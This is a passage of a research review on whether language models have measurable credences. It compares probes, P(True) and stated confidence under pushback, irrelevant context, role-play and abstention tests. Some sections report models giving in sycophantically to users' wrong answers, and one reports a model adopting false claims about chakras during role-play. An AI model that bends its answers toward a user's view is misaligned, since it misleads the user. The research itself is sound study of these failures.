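| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Sequence likelihood, the probe and P(True) ranked answers equally well at first, but only P(True) still ranked them as well after the user pushed a wrong answer. The lower ECE of verbal confidence is not a real improvement, because the model's average stated confidence remained about 0.3 below its accuracy. These figures cover one model, one dataset and one type of message. When the question was repeated, P(True) also stayed steady in four other models, with an average change of at most 0.03.

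Tran argues that readouts that respond to different messages and disagree about the same dialogue cannot all estimate one underlying confidence. That conclusion is too strong if each readout is an imperfect measurement. Three of them had an AUROC of 0.85 before the user replied, so they could all measure the same signal with different errors, such as the effect of repetition on sequence likelihood.

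The model's behavior also showed some sign of doubt where the probe's score rose. When Tran let the model abstain, it abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62% of those that had stayed right. Asking up to three more times fixed only two of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

Real documents had a similar effect to the user's answers. Across four models, a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while a sentence without it fixed 2% to 12%. Among answers that had been right twice, sentences without the right answer cut accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

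### Details that cannot matter

A retrieved sentence might contain a weak clue even if it lacks the answer. To rule this out, *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses physics problems with details that provably cannot affect the solution. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square meters. But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 lower at 80 square meters than at 10, which makes the answer 2.8 times less probable.

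The benchmark contains 155 sets of four such prompts. In most sets only an irrelevant quantity varies, and in 15 the same relevant quantity appears in different units. A computer algebra system checked that the right answer was the same throughout each set. Mishra and colleagues counted a set as sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 from the first prompt to any of the others. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 50% of the 140 sets in the main test and Llama 3.1 8B on 23%. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem, a torque of 6.9 newton-meters in a separate system made the correct answer, 6.928, more than 20,000 times less probable.

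These results concern only sequence likelihood, so they don't show that a probe would be steadier. Mishra and colleagues trained their probe to predict which sets were sensitive, not whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.760, versus 0.727 for a classifier based on the entropy (spread) of the model's next-token probabilities. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.141).

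A correctness probe did just as well, at 0.766, so part of the signal probably reflects how difficult the problem is. The sensitivity probe still scored 0.738 without the part of the signal that correctness explained. To compare stability directly, researchers could apply the correctness probe to the same right answer in all four prompts and measure how much its score changes.

### Premises before a claim

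The same question arises for truth probes when other sentences come before a claim. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, paired claims with premises, such as "In New York, days are shortest in December" with "December is during the winter for New York". They then replaced the premise with a different sentence or with random characters. To express the effect of the replacement relative to that of a real premise, they used

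error = |p(claim after replacement) − p(claim alone)| / |p(claim after premise) − p(claim alone)|.

If a claim scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after its premise and 0.65 after an unrelated sentence, the error is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. An ideal readout has an error of 0. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on school science questions, at the layer where each probe had the lowest errors overall. The output readout compares the probabilities of the words "correct" and "incorrect", much like P(True):

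| Readout | Supported claim, alone | After its premise | Error, random characters | Error, other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mean difference, trained without premises | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
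| Mean difference, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

For probes trained on claims alone, meaningless text moved the score almost as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced these errors substantially, and the resulting probes separated relevant from irrelevant context better than the output readout did. But their scores also moved much more overall. The premise raised the score of a supported claim by 0.42 for the logistic regression trained with premises and by 0.11 for the output. Multiplying these increases by each readout's error for another sentence suggests that irrelevant text moved the probe by roughly 0.24 and the output by 0.10. By this rough estimate, the probe is more sensitive to relevant context than the output is, but not more stable.

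Some movement after "another sentence" may also be legitimate, because for the science questions those sentences came from a pool that the dataset's creators had ranked as potentially relevant. This reason does not apply to movement after random characters.

Schouten and colleagues distinguish a prior belief, which ignores the context, from a conditional belief, which takes the context as true. They found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises, so they saw no sign of a separate prior belief. In Llama-2-13B, they also shifted the activations for a premise toward "false" along the truth direction, which lowered the probability of claims that followed from the premise by up to about 10 percentage points. The model therefore appears to use its representation of earlier sentences when it evaluates later ones.

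Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions arise would predict this. It could also help explain why, in experiments by Dies and colleagues, invented statements placed before a question disrupted models' verdicts.

The truth direction itself also changes with context. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that it turned further when the context contradicted what the model learned in training than when the context agreed. However, the paper computed a new direction for each statement in each context, so the angles do not show how far a frozen probe's score would move. The turn was not consistently related to changes in the model's output probabilities.

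### Reversals in long conversations

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports the largest shifts. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they subtracted the probe's log-odds for the wrong answer from its log-odds for the right one, then added up the differences to get a margin. For a single question where the right answer has log-odds of 2 and the wrong one −1.5, the margin is 3.5. A negative margin means that the probe favors the wrong answers overall.

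A short prompt that declared today "opposite day" and gave two examples of false answers was enough to reverse the margin. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data. The new probe separated true from false answers whether or not the model was meant to reverse them.

They then placed a prewritten conversation before each question. In one conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on science questions and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. In this case, the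 internal readout was no more stable than the output.

Some of the consciousness questions have disputed answers, which makes those results harder to score, so Lampinen and colleagues added the chakra conversation. They tested only a small number of conversations. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be more prone to it. CCS did no better, usually performing worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic and sometimes failing on basic facts as well.

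### Belief, representation or role

A frozen probe's score could change because the model's belief changed, because the model now represents the same belief along a different direction, or because the model is playing a role. Two tests would help distinguish these explanations. The first ends the role without adding evidence, for example by asking the model to step out of character. The second trains a new probe on unrelated facts inside the same conversation, then applies it to the disputed claims.

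| What changed | After the role ends | New probe's verdict on the disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | Frozen probe's score stays changed | Changed |
| The representation of the same belief | Frozen probe's score may stay changed or return | Original |
| The role | Frozen probe's score returns | Changed while the role lasts |

The new probe's training data must exclude the disputed claims. If the activations for "Yes" and "No" have swapped, a probe trained on those claims with correct labels will reverse its direction and look accurate, whatever the model now treats as true.

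Role-play best explains the changes in readouts during the long conversations. The frozen probe still worked on basic facts, so the truth direction had not moved for those, and the model's own answers also changed. When two copies of a model followed a scripted argument about whether they were conscious, the probe's readout flipped depending on which side the model was playing. Arguments can be evidence, but a belief based on all the arguments so far shouldn't reverse whenever the speaker changes. Stories that the prompt presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model itself had apparently made the claims.

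Tran's results are less clear. The rise in the probe readout is unlikely to reflect a change of belief, because asking again provides no evidence and P(True) hardly moved. The probe was trained only on first answers, so it may have been inaccurate on the activations of second answers. But the readout also rose with a probe trained on second answers, which counts against this explanation. Tran planned to separate the effect of the dialogue from that of the answer by running the model on each answer without the dialogue. The check failed because the procedure did not reproduce the original activations closely enough.

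Comparing layers could also help. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites work that traced sycophantic answers to late layers overriding a correct representation from earlier ones. If that is right, the readout from a middle-layer probe should stay the same while the output changes to agree with the user. Lampinen and colleagues instead found the reversal in nearly every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the network. Brief pushback and extended role-play may therefore affect a model differently. Running both kinds of conversation on one model with the same probes would test this.

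Behavior alone can show that a model is complying without showing what it believes. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave models false theorems to prove, which they often tried to do. When Qwen3-4B was instead asked to prove the opposite of each theorem, it tried in 97.7% of cases. The instruction clearly determined what the model attempted, but a model with no view about the theorem would behave the same way. The test therefore rules out a firm belief in the false theorem without establishing a belief in the true one. A stronger test would be to ask the model about other claims that follow from the disputed one. If a conversation has changed the model's credence, its answers to those questions should change as well, even after the role has ended.

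## Would a stable readout be the model's credence?

Stability alone is weak evidence that a readout is the model's credence, because many other quantities are stable too. Suppose a probe tracks how widely people believe a claim. It might give "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" a score of 0.9 under every wording, even if the model always answers that the claim is false. To be a credence, a number also has to fit with the model's other credences and help explain the model's behavior. Both probes and outputs have had mixed results on these tests.

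### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of measuring a person's credences don't work on a language model. An experimenter can offer someone a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, and the choice shows which claim the person finds more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker of truth that the model uses when it works out what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

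| Standard | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores are mostly right for claims the model should know | "Paris is in France" gets 0.3 |
| Coherence | The scores obey the rules of probability and don't change when a claim is reworded | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get 0.9 |
| Uniformity | The same representation, read the same way, works in every subject | A high score means "true" for cities and "false" for arithmetic |
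| Use | The representation guides what the model does | Changing the representation never changes an answer |

Prompt stability is part of coherence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so Herrmann and Levinstein expect them to get the same score. But a constant readout of 0.5 is perfectly stable and still incoherent, because the rules of probability require a contradiction such as "Paris is in France and Paris is not in France" to get 0.

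Even full coherence would not show that a readout is the model's credence, because truth in an imaginary world obeys the same logic as actual truth. A readout of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be both coherent and stable. Researchers can rule out that readout by testing its accuracy, but they can test accuracy only on settled claims. For those claims, "true", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners" nearly always coincide, so accuracy tests can rarely show which of these a readout tracks.

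Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against all four standards. Accuracy was high in large models, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Varied training data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence, the standard that includes stability, was only moderate. They conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief, at least on philosophical accounts that define a belief by the role it plays.

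### Do the objections to output confidence apply to probes?

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) treat a credence as a real mental state that, together with what an agent wants, explains the agent's behavior. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

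Keeling and Street consider verbal confidence unreliable because models choose their words partly at random, so a model that states 75% could have stated a different number. Asking many times and counting the answers reduces this problem, but the counts depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If a model favors "Yes" over "No" by 4:1 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" appears in 80% of samples. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16:1 and raises the share to 94%. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, but they still see no clear reason to expect the resulting frequencies to match a credence.

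Getting a model's credence in a claim from its token probabilities requires a conversion rule. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about Paris with these probabilities: "Yes" 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.15 and irrelevant words 0.05. Counting only "Yes" gives 0.50, and adding "Sure" gives 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by the total for clear answers, 0.80, gives 0.75. "Probably" is also a reasonable answer, but there is no obvious way to combine its 0.15 with the rest. Asking an equivalent question also changes the probabilities, so any rule involves an arbitrary choice of wording.

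A perfectly stable P(True) would remove only this last objection, because the choice of wording would no longer matter. Researchers would still have to justify the rule that turns token probabilities into a credence.

Keeling and Street explicitly leave probes out of this argument and discuss them only when they ask whether models have credences at all. They accept that a successful probe shows that activations contain information about truth, but that information need not come from a belief. If a model had desires about claims that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could predict truth by reading those desires. A model might also represent claims as true or false, with no degrees in between.

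Their objections about randomness do not apply to a probe that reads a fixed text, because neither sampling nor temperature affects the activations it reads. The conversion problem remains, because doubling a linear probe's weights and constant doubles its log-odds without changing any classification, just as halving the temperature does for a choice between "Yes" and "No". Probe scores also change with wording, so a researcher who uses a probe has to favor one wording too.

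### What calibration adds

Calibration sets the scale of a probe's scores by how often statements are true, which is a fact about the statements rather than the model's behavior. Suppose a calibration set contains 100 statements with about the same raw score, 80 true and 20 false. Calibration converts that score to 0.80. If the researcher doubles the number of false statements in the set, 80 true and 40 false statements have that score, and the same activations now get 0.67. The model hasn't changed, so at most one of these numbers can be its credence.

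A calibrated probe tells people how much to trust a claim, given the activations the claim produces. Its output need not be the model's credence, just as a calibrated barometer can give the probability of rain without having any opinion about the weather. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou note that calibration depends on the test data and that even a trivially incoherent readout can achieve it. They found that widely used confidence measures looked well calibrated but systematically violated the conditions for coherent beliefs.

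A probe would provide better evidence if it could predict something it was not trained on, such as how readily the model changes its answers when someone questions them.

### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They use "stability" to mean how well a belief holds up alongside other claims the model accepts, not whether its score survives rewording. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should remain probable given anything the believer does not reject.

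Their measure has four steps:

1. Use the three-way probe sAwMIL to estimate the probability that each statement is true, false or neither. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable category, and as rejected if "false" is.
2. Set a threshold equal to the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs.
3. For each belief P and each other statement x that the model does not reject, give the model the text "Given x, P" and use a second probe to estimate the probability that it is true.
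4. Calculate the share of these estimates that stay above the threshold. If 176 of 200 do, the belief's graded stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 instruction-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Graded stability was highest for statements about cities, where the median of the models' averages was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for word definitions. In the typical model, a belief's probability explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile across models. This could reflect how the models relate claims to one another, but the researchers acknowledge it could also come from using the same statements and probing method for every model.

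The second probe's estimates are not conditional credences in the ordinary sense, because they can't represent evidence in favor of a claim. In the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is true only when P is true and x is not false, so in a coherent system it can never be more likely to be true than P alone. But learning that it is raining, for example, should raise someone's credence that the streets are wet.

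The training labels also don't depend on whether x supports P. "Given x, P" gets the same label as P when x is true or neither, and the label "neither" when x is false. If adding x lowers the score, the cause may be the extra text rather than a conflict between the claims. Schouten and colleagues found that random characters before a claim moved some probes' scores almost as much as a relevant premise did.

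To test coherence, Dies and colleagues took the three probabilities for x, the three for P and the three for "Given x, P", and checked whether one consistent set of credences could produce all nine. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly. They then calculated the smallest root-mean-square change to the nine numbers that would make each pair pass. The median change was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicine and 0.062 for word definitions.

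These distances can understate errors in individual numbers because they average over nine of them. If two numbers have to move by 0.11 each and the other seven are already right, the distance is 0.052. A probe can also get a small distance by being confident, since the nine numbers are almost coherent whenever x, P and "Given x, P" all have a probability of "true" close to 1, whatever the claims are about. The paper's alternative method shows incoherence more clearly, because it gave "x and P" and "P and x" different probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein use almost the same example of something a belief should not do.

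To test behavior, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different graded stability. They asked each model whether the statements were true, then challenged its answers three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge, they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. If this probability starts at 0.95 and then becomes 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, it has moved by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.15, or about 0.12 on average.

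The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicine and 0.022 for word definitions. The 95% confidence interval was above zero in 11 combinations, below zero in one, and included zero in 24. With a mean-difference probe, the association with behavior was less consistent.

This is still better evidence than calibration, because the probes were trained on truth labels and not on how models respond to challenges. But the main analysis included only pairs in which the model's first answers agreed with the probe, so it can't show which is the better guide when the probe and the output disagree. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as estimates based on the model's representations, not as direct observations of a single underlying credence.

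### Confidence and the choice to answer

The most direct evidence on whether models use their confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers also recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, calibrated on a separate set of questions. They then repeated the questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier option probability predicted whether it would abstain far better than question difficulty did.

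Verbal confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for option probability, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the stated confidence to see whether the choice to abstain would change.

Their causal evidence comes from shifting Gemma 3 27B's activations along an internal direction. To find the direction, they selected 25 questions on which the model favored its best answer over abstaining by a wide margin and 25 on which the margin was narrow, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence end of the direction to 7.0% at the high-confidence end.

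The direction may represent an inclination to abstain as much as confidence in an answer, because the researchers defined it partly by the probability of abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a shift between those probabilities is almost the same as the choice.

The researchers also tested whether a hidden, more accurate signal of correctness guides abstention, and found no sign of one. After they accounted for stated confidence and the option probability, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). However, the activations contained little information about correctness in the first place, since a probe trained on them predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.59.

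Even when a number predicts a model's choices, it may not be on the same scale as the credence behind them. In one experiment, GPT-4o was told to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. At an option probability of 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 46%. If it had simply applied the instruction to that probability, this would have happened at a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o may have treated mistakes as especially bad, but a less cautious model with a credence of 46% would make the same choice, so the choice alone does not reveal the credence.

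Behavior also depends on the prompt. Gemma rarely abstained with the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, the model abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. Defining a model's credence by its behavior therefore doesn't avoid the problem of instability across prompts.

### Why probes and stated confidence disagree

Early studies found that probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers about whether claims were true, and some researchers concluded that models lie. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) gave other explanations that don't require the model to lie. Often the probe was more accurate mainly because it was better calibrated when the model was uncertain. In other cases, the probe and the output did better on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy.

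In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. They trained one probe on Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

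This is weak evidence that the two signals are separate. Perpendicular probes can still agree on most inputs, and random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Miao and Ungar found a stronger relationship when they compared differences in average activations instead of probe weights. The confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model had to give only a rating, but as low as −0.63 when it had to give a rating and a solution.

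They attribute the reversal to reasoning that interferes with the model's confidence. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the request was enough to reverse the relationship between the two directions, so that relationship is unstable across prompts.

Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they adjusted the activations until the stated confidence was close to the probe's estimate. On math problems, this reduced the calibration error of Mistral 7B from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The same method would work with an accurate estimate from outside the model, so the result does not show that the probe had found the model's own credence.

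Some of the distortion comes from identifiable parts of a model. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) studied questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly with high confidence. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and asked the model to rate its confidence again. In some cases, the model's preference for high ratings fell even though the answer was now correct. They used these cases to find the 3,000 internal connections, less than 0.6% of the total, that contributed most to the high ratings. Removing these connections reduced the preference for high ratings by 74% to 79%.

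Adjusting ten of the components involved lowered the calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 in the Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the Llama model. For Llama, the setting with the lowest calibration error did not have the best Brier score, so part of the improvement may come from moving every rating toward the average success rate. The experiments show that a model can state high confidence for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is right, but not that removing the inflation reveals an underlying credence.

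Different rating formats may also draw on a common internal signal. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes confidence directions from three formats: 0 to 9, 1 to 100, and a choice of low, medium or high. In the middle to late layers, the directions from the 1–100 and low/medium/high formats could also steer ratings on the 0–9 scale. They became less effective near the end of the network, which the paper attributes to the different words in the prompts. This is some of the best support for the idea that internal signals are steadier than outputs when the confidence request changes, although the experiment tests steering rather than the stability of a frozen probe's scores.

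### Five interpretations

On one view, the probe measures the model's credence and the outputs distort it. We would then expect some components to inflate stated confidence whether or not the answer is right, and Zhao and colleagues found such components. This view fits representational accounts of belief, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require an internal representation with the same content as the belief. Its main difficulty is that researchers fit truth probes to labels, so a probe may recover information that the model never uses. Equally reasonable probes can also give different results for the same claim. In the role-play about chakras, the probe's readout reversed along with the model's answers.

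The opposite view is that the credence is whichever output guides the model's actions. The best argument for this view is that credences are meant to explain behavior, and output confidence does predict when a model will abstain. But stated confidence and option probabilities both predict abstention, and they often differ. Behavior also doesn't always follow either one. For example, the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested declined to answer about a quarter of the questions on which they had stated high confidence.

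A model could instead have several confidence-like states. In the abstention study, stated confidence and the option probability each helped predict the choice. This alone doesn't show that they are separate signals, because two noisy measures of the same state would also predict better together than apart. The activations just before Gemma's answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the option probability. If both measures drew on one shared state and nothing else in those activations, their correlation would be about √0.39 × √0.58 = 0.48. The actual correlations in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* were about 0.3 to 0.4, which suggests that the signals are at least partly separate. This view is hard to test unless we can say in advance which state will guide which choice, because it could otherwise fit almost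 any result.

Some philosophers allow a credence to be imprecise, meaning a range of probabilities rather than a single number. If P(True) is 0.70, a probe gives 0.85 and the model states 0.95, the model's credence might be the whole range from 0.70 to 0.95. Keeling and Street object that choosing one wording or readout is arbitrary, and using the range avoids that choice. But the range also includes measurement error. Adding a badly trained probe that gives 0.10 would widen it to 0.10–0.95 without any change in the model. To support this view, researchers would need to show that the model's choices are unsettled within the range for some reason other than noise.

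The model may also have no credence at all. It could store information relevant to truth and draw on different parts of it for different requests, which would explain why the readouts disagree and change with wording or role. But *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) points out that probes may give incoherent results either because the model has no beliefs about the claims or because the probes failed to find them. Human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, though Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that researchers still need some standard of rationality, because any behavior is consistent with a sufficiently strange set of beliefs. Anyone who thinks models have no credences must explain why pushing activations along a truth direction changes their answers, although beliefs without degrees could explain that too.

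Researchers could test these views by pushing the activations for a claim along a truth direction, then measuring P(True), stated confidence, whether the model abstains, and its answers about claims that follow from the first one. If the model has a single credence, all of these should change together, however the prompt is worded. If it has several confidence-like states, only some of these measures may change. If only the probe's score changes, the probe was reading information that the model doesn't use.
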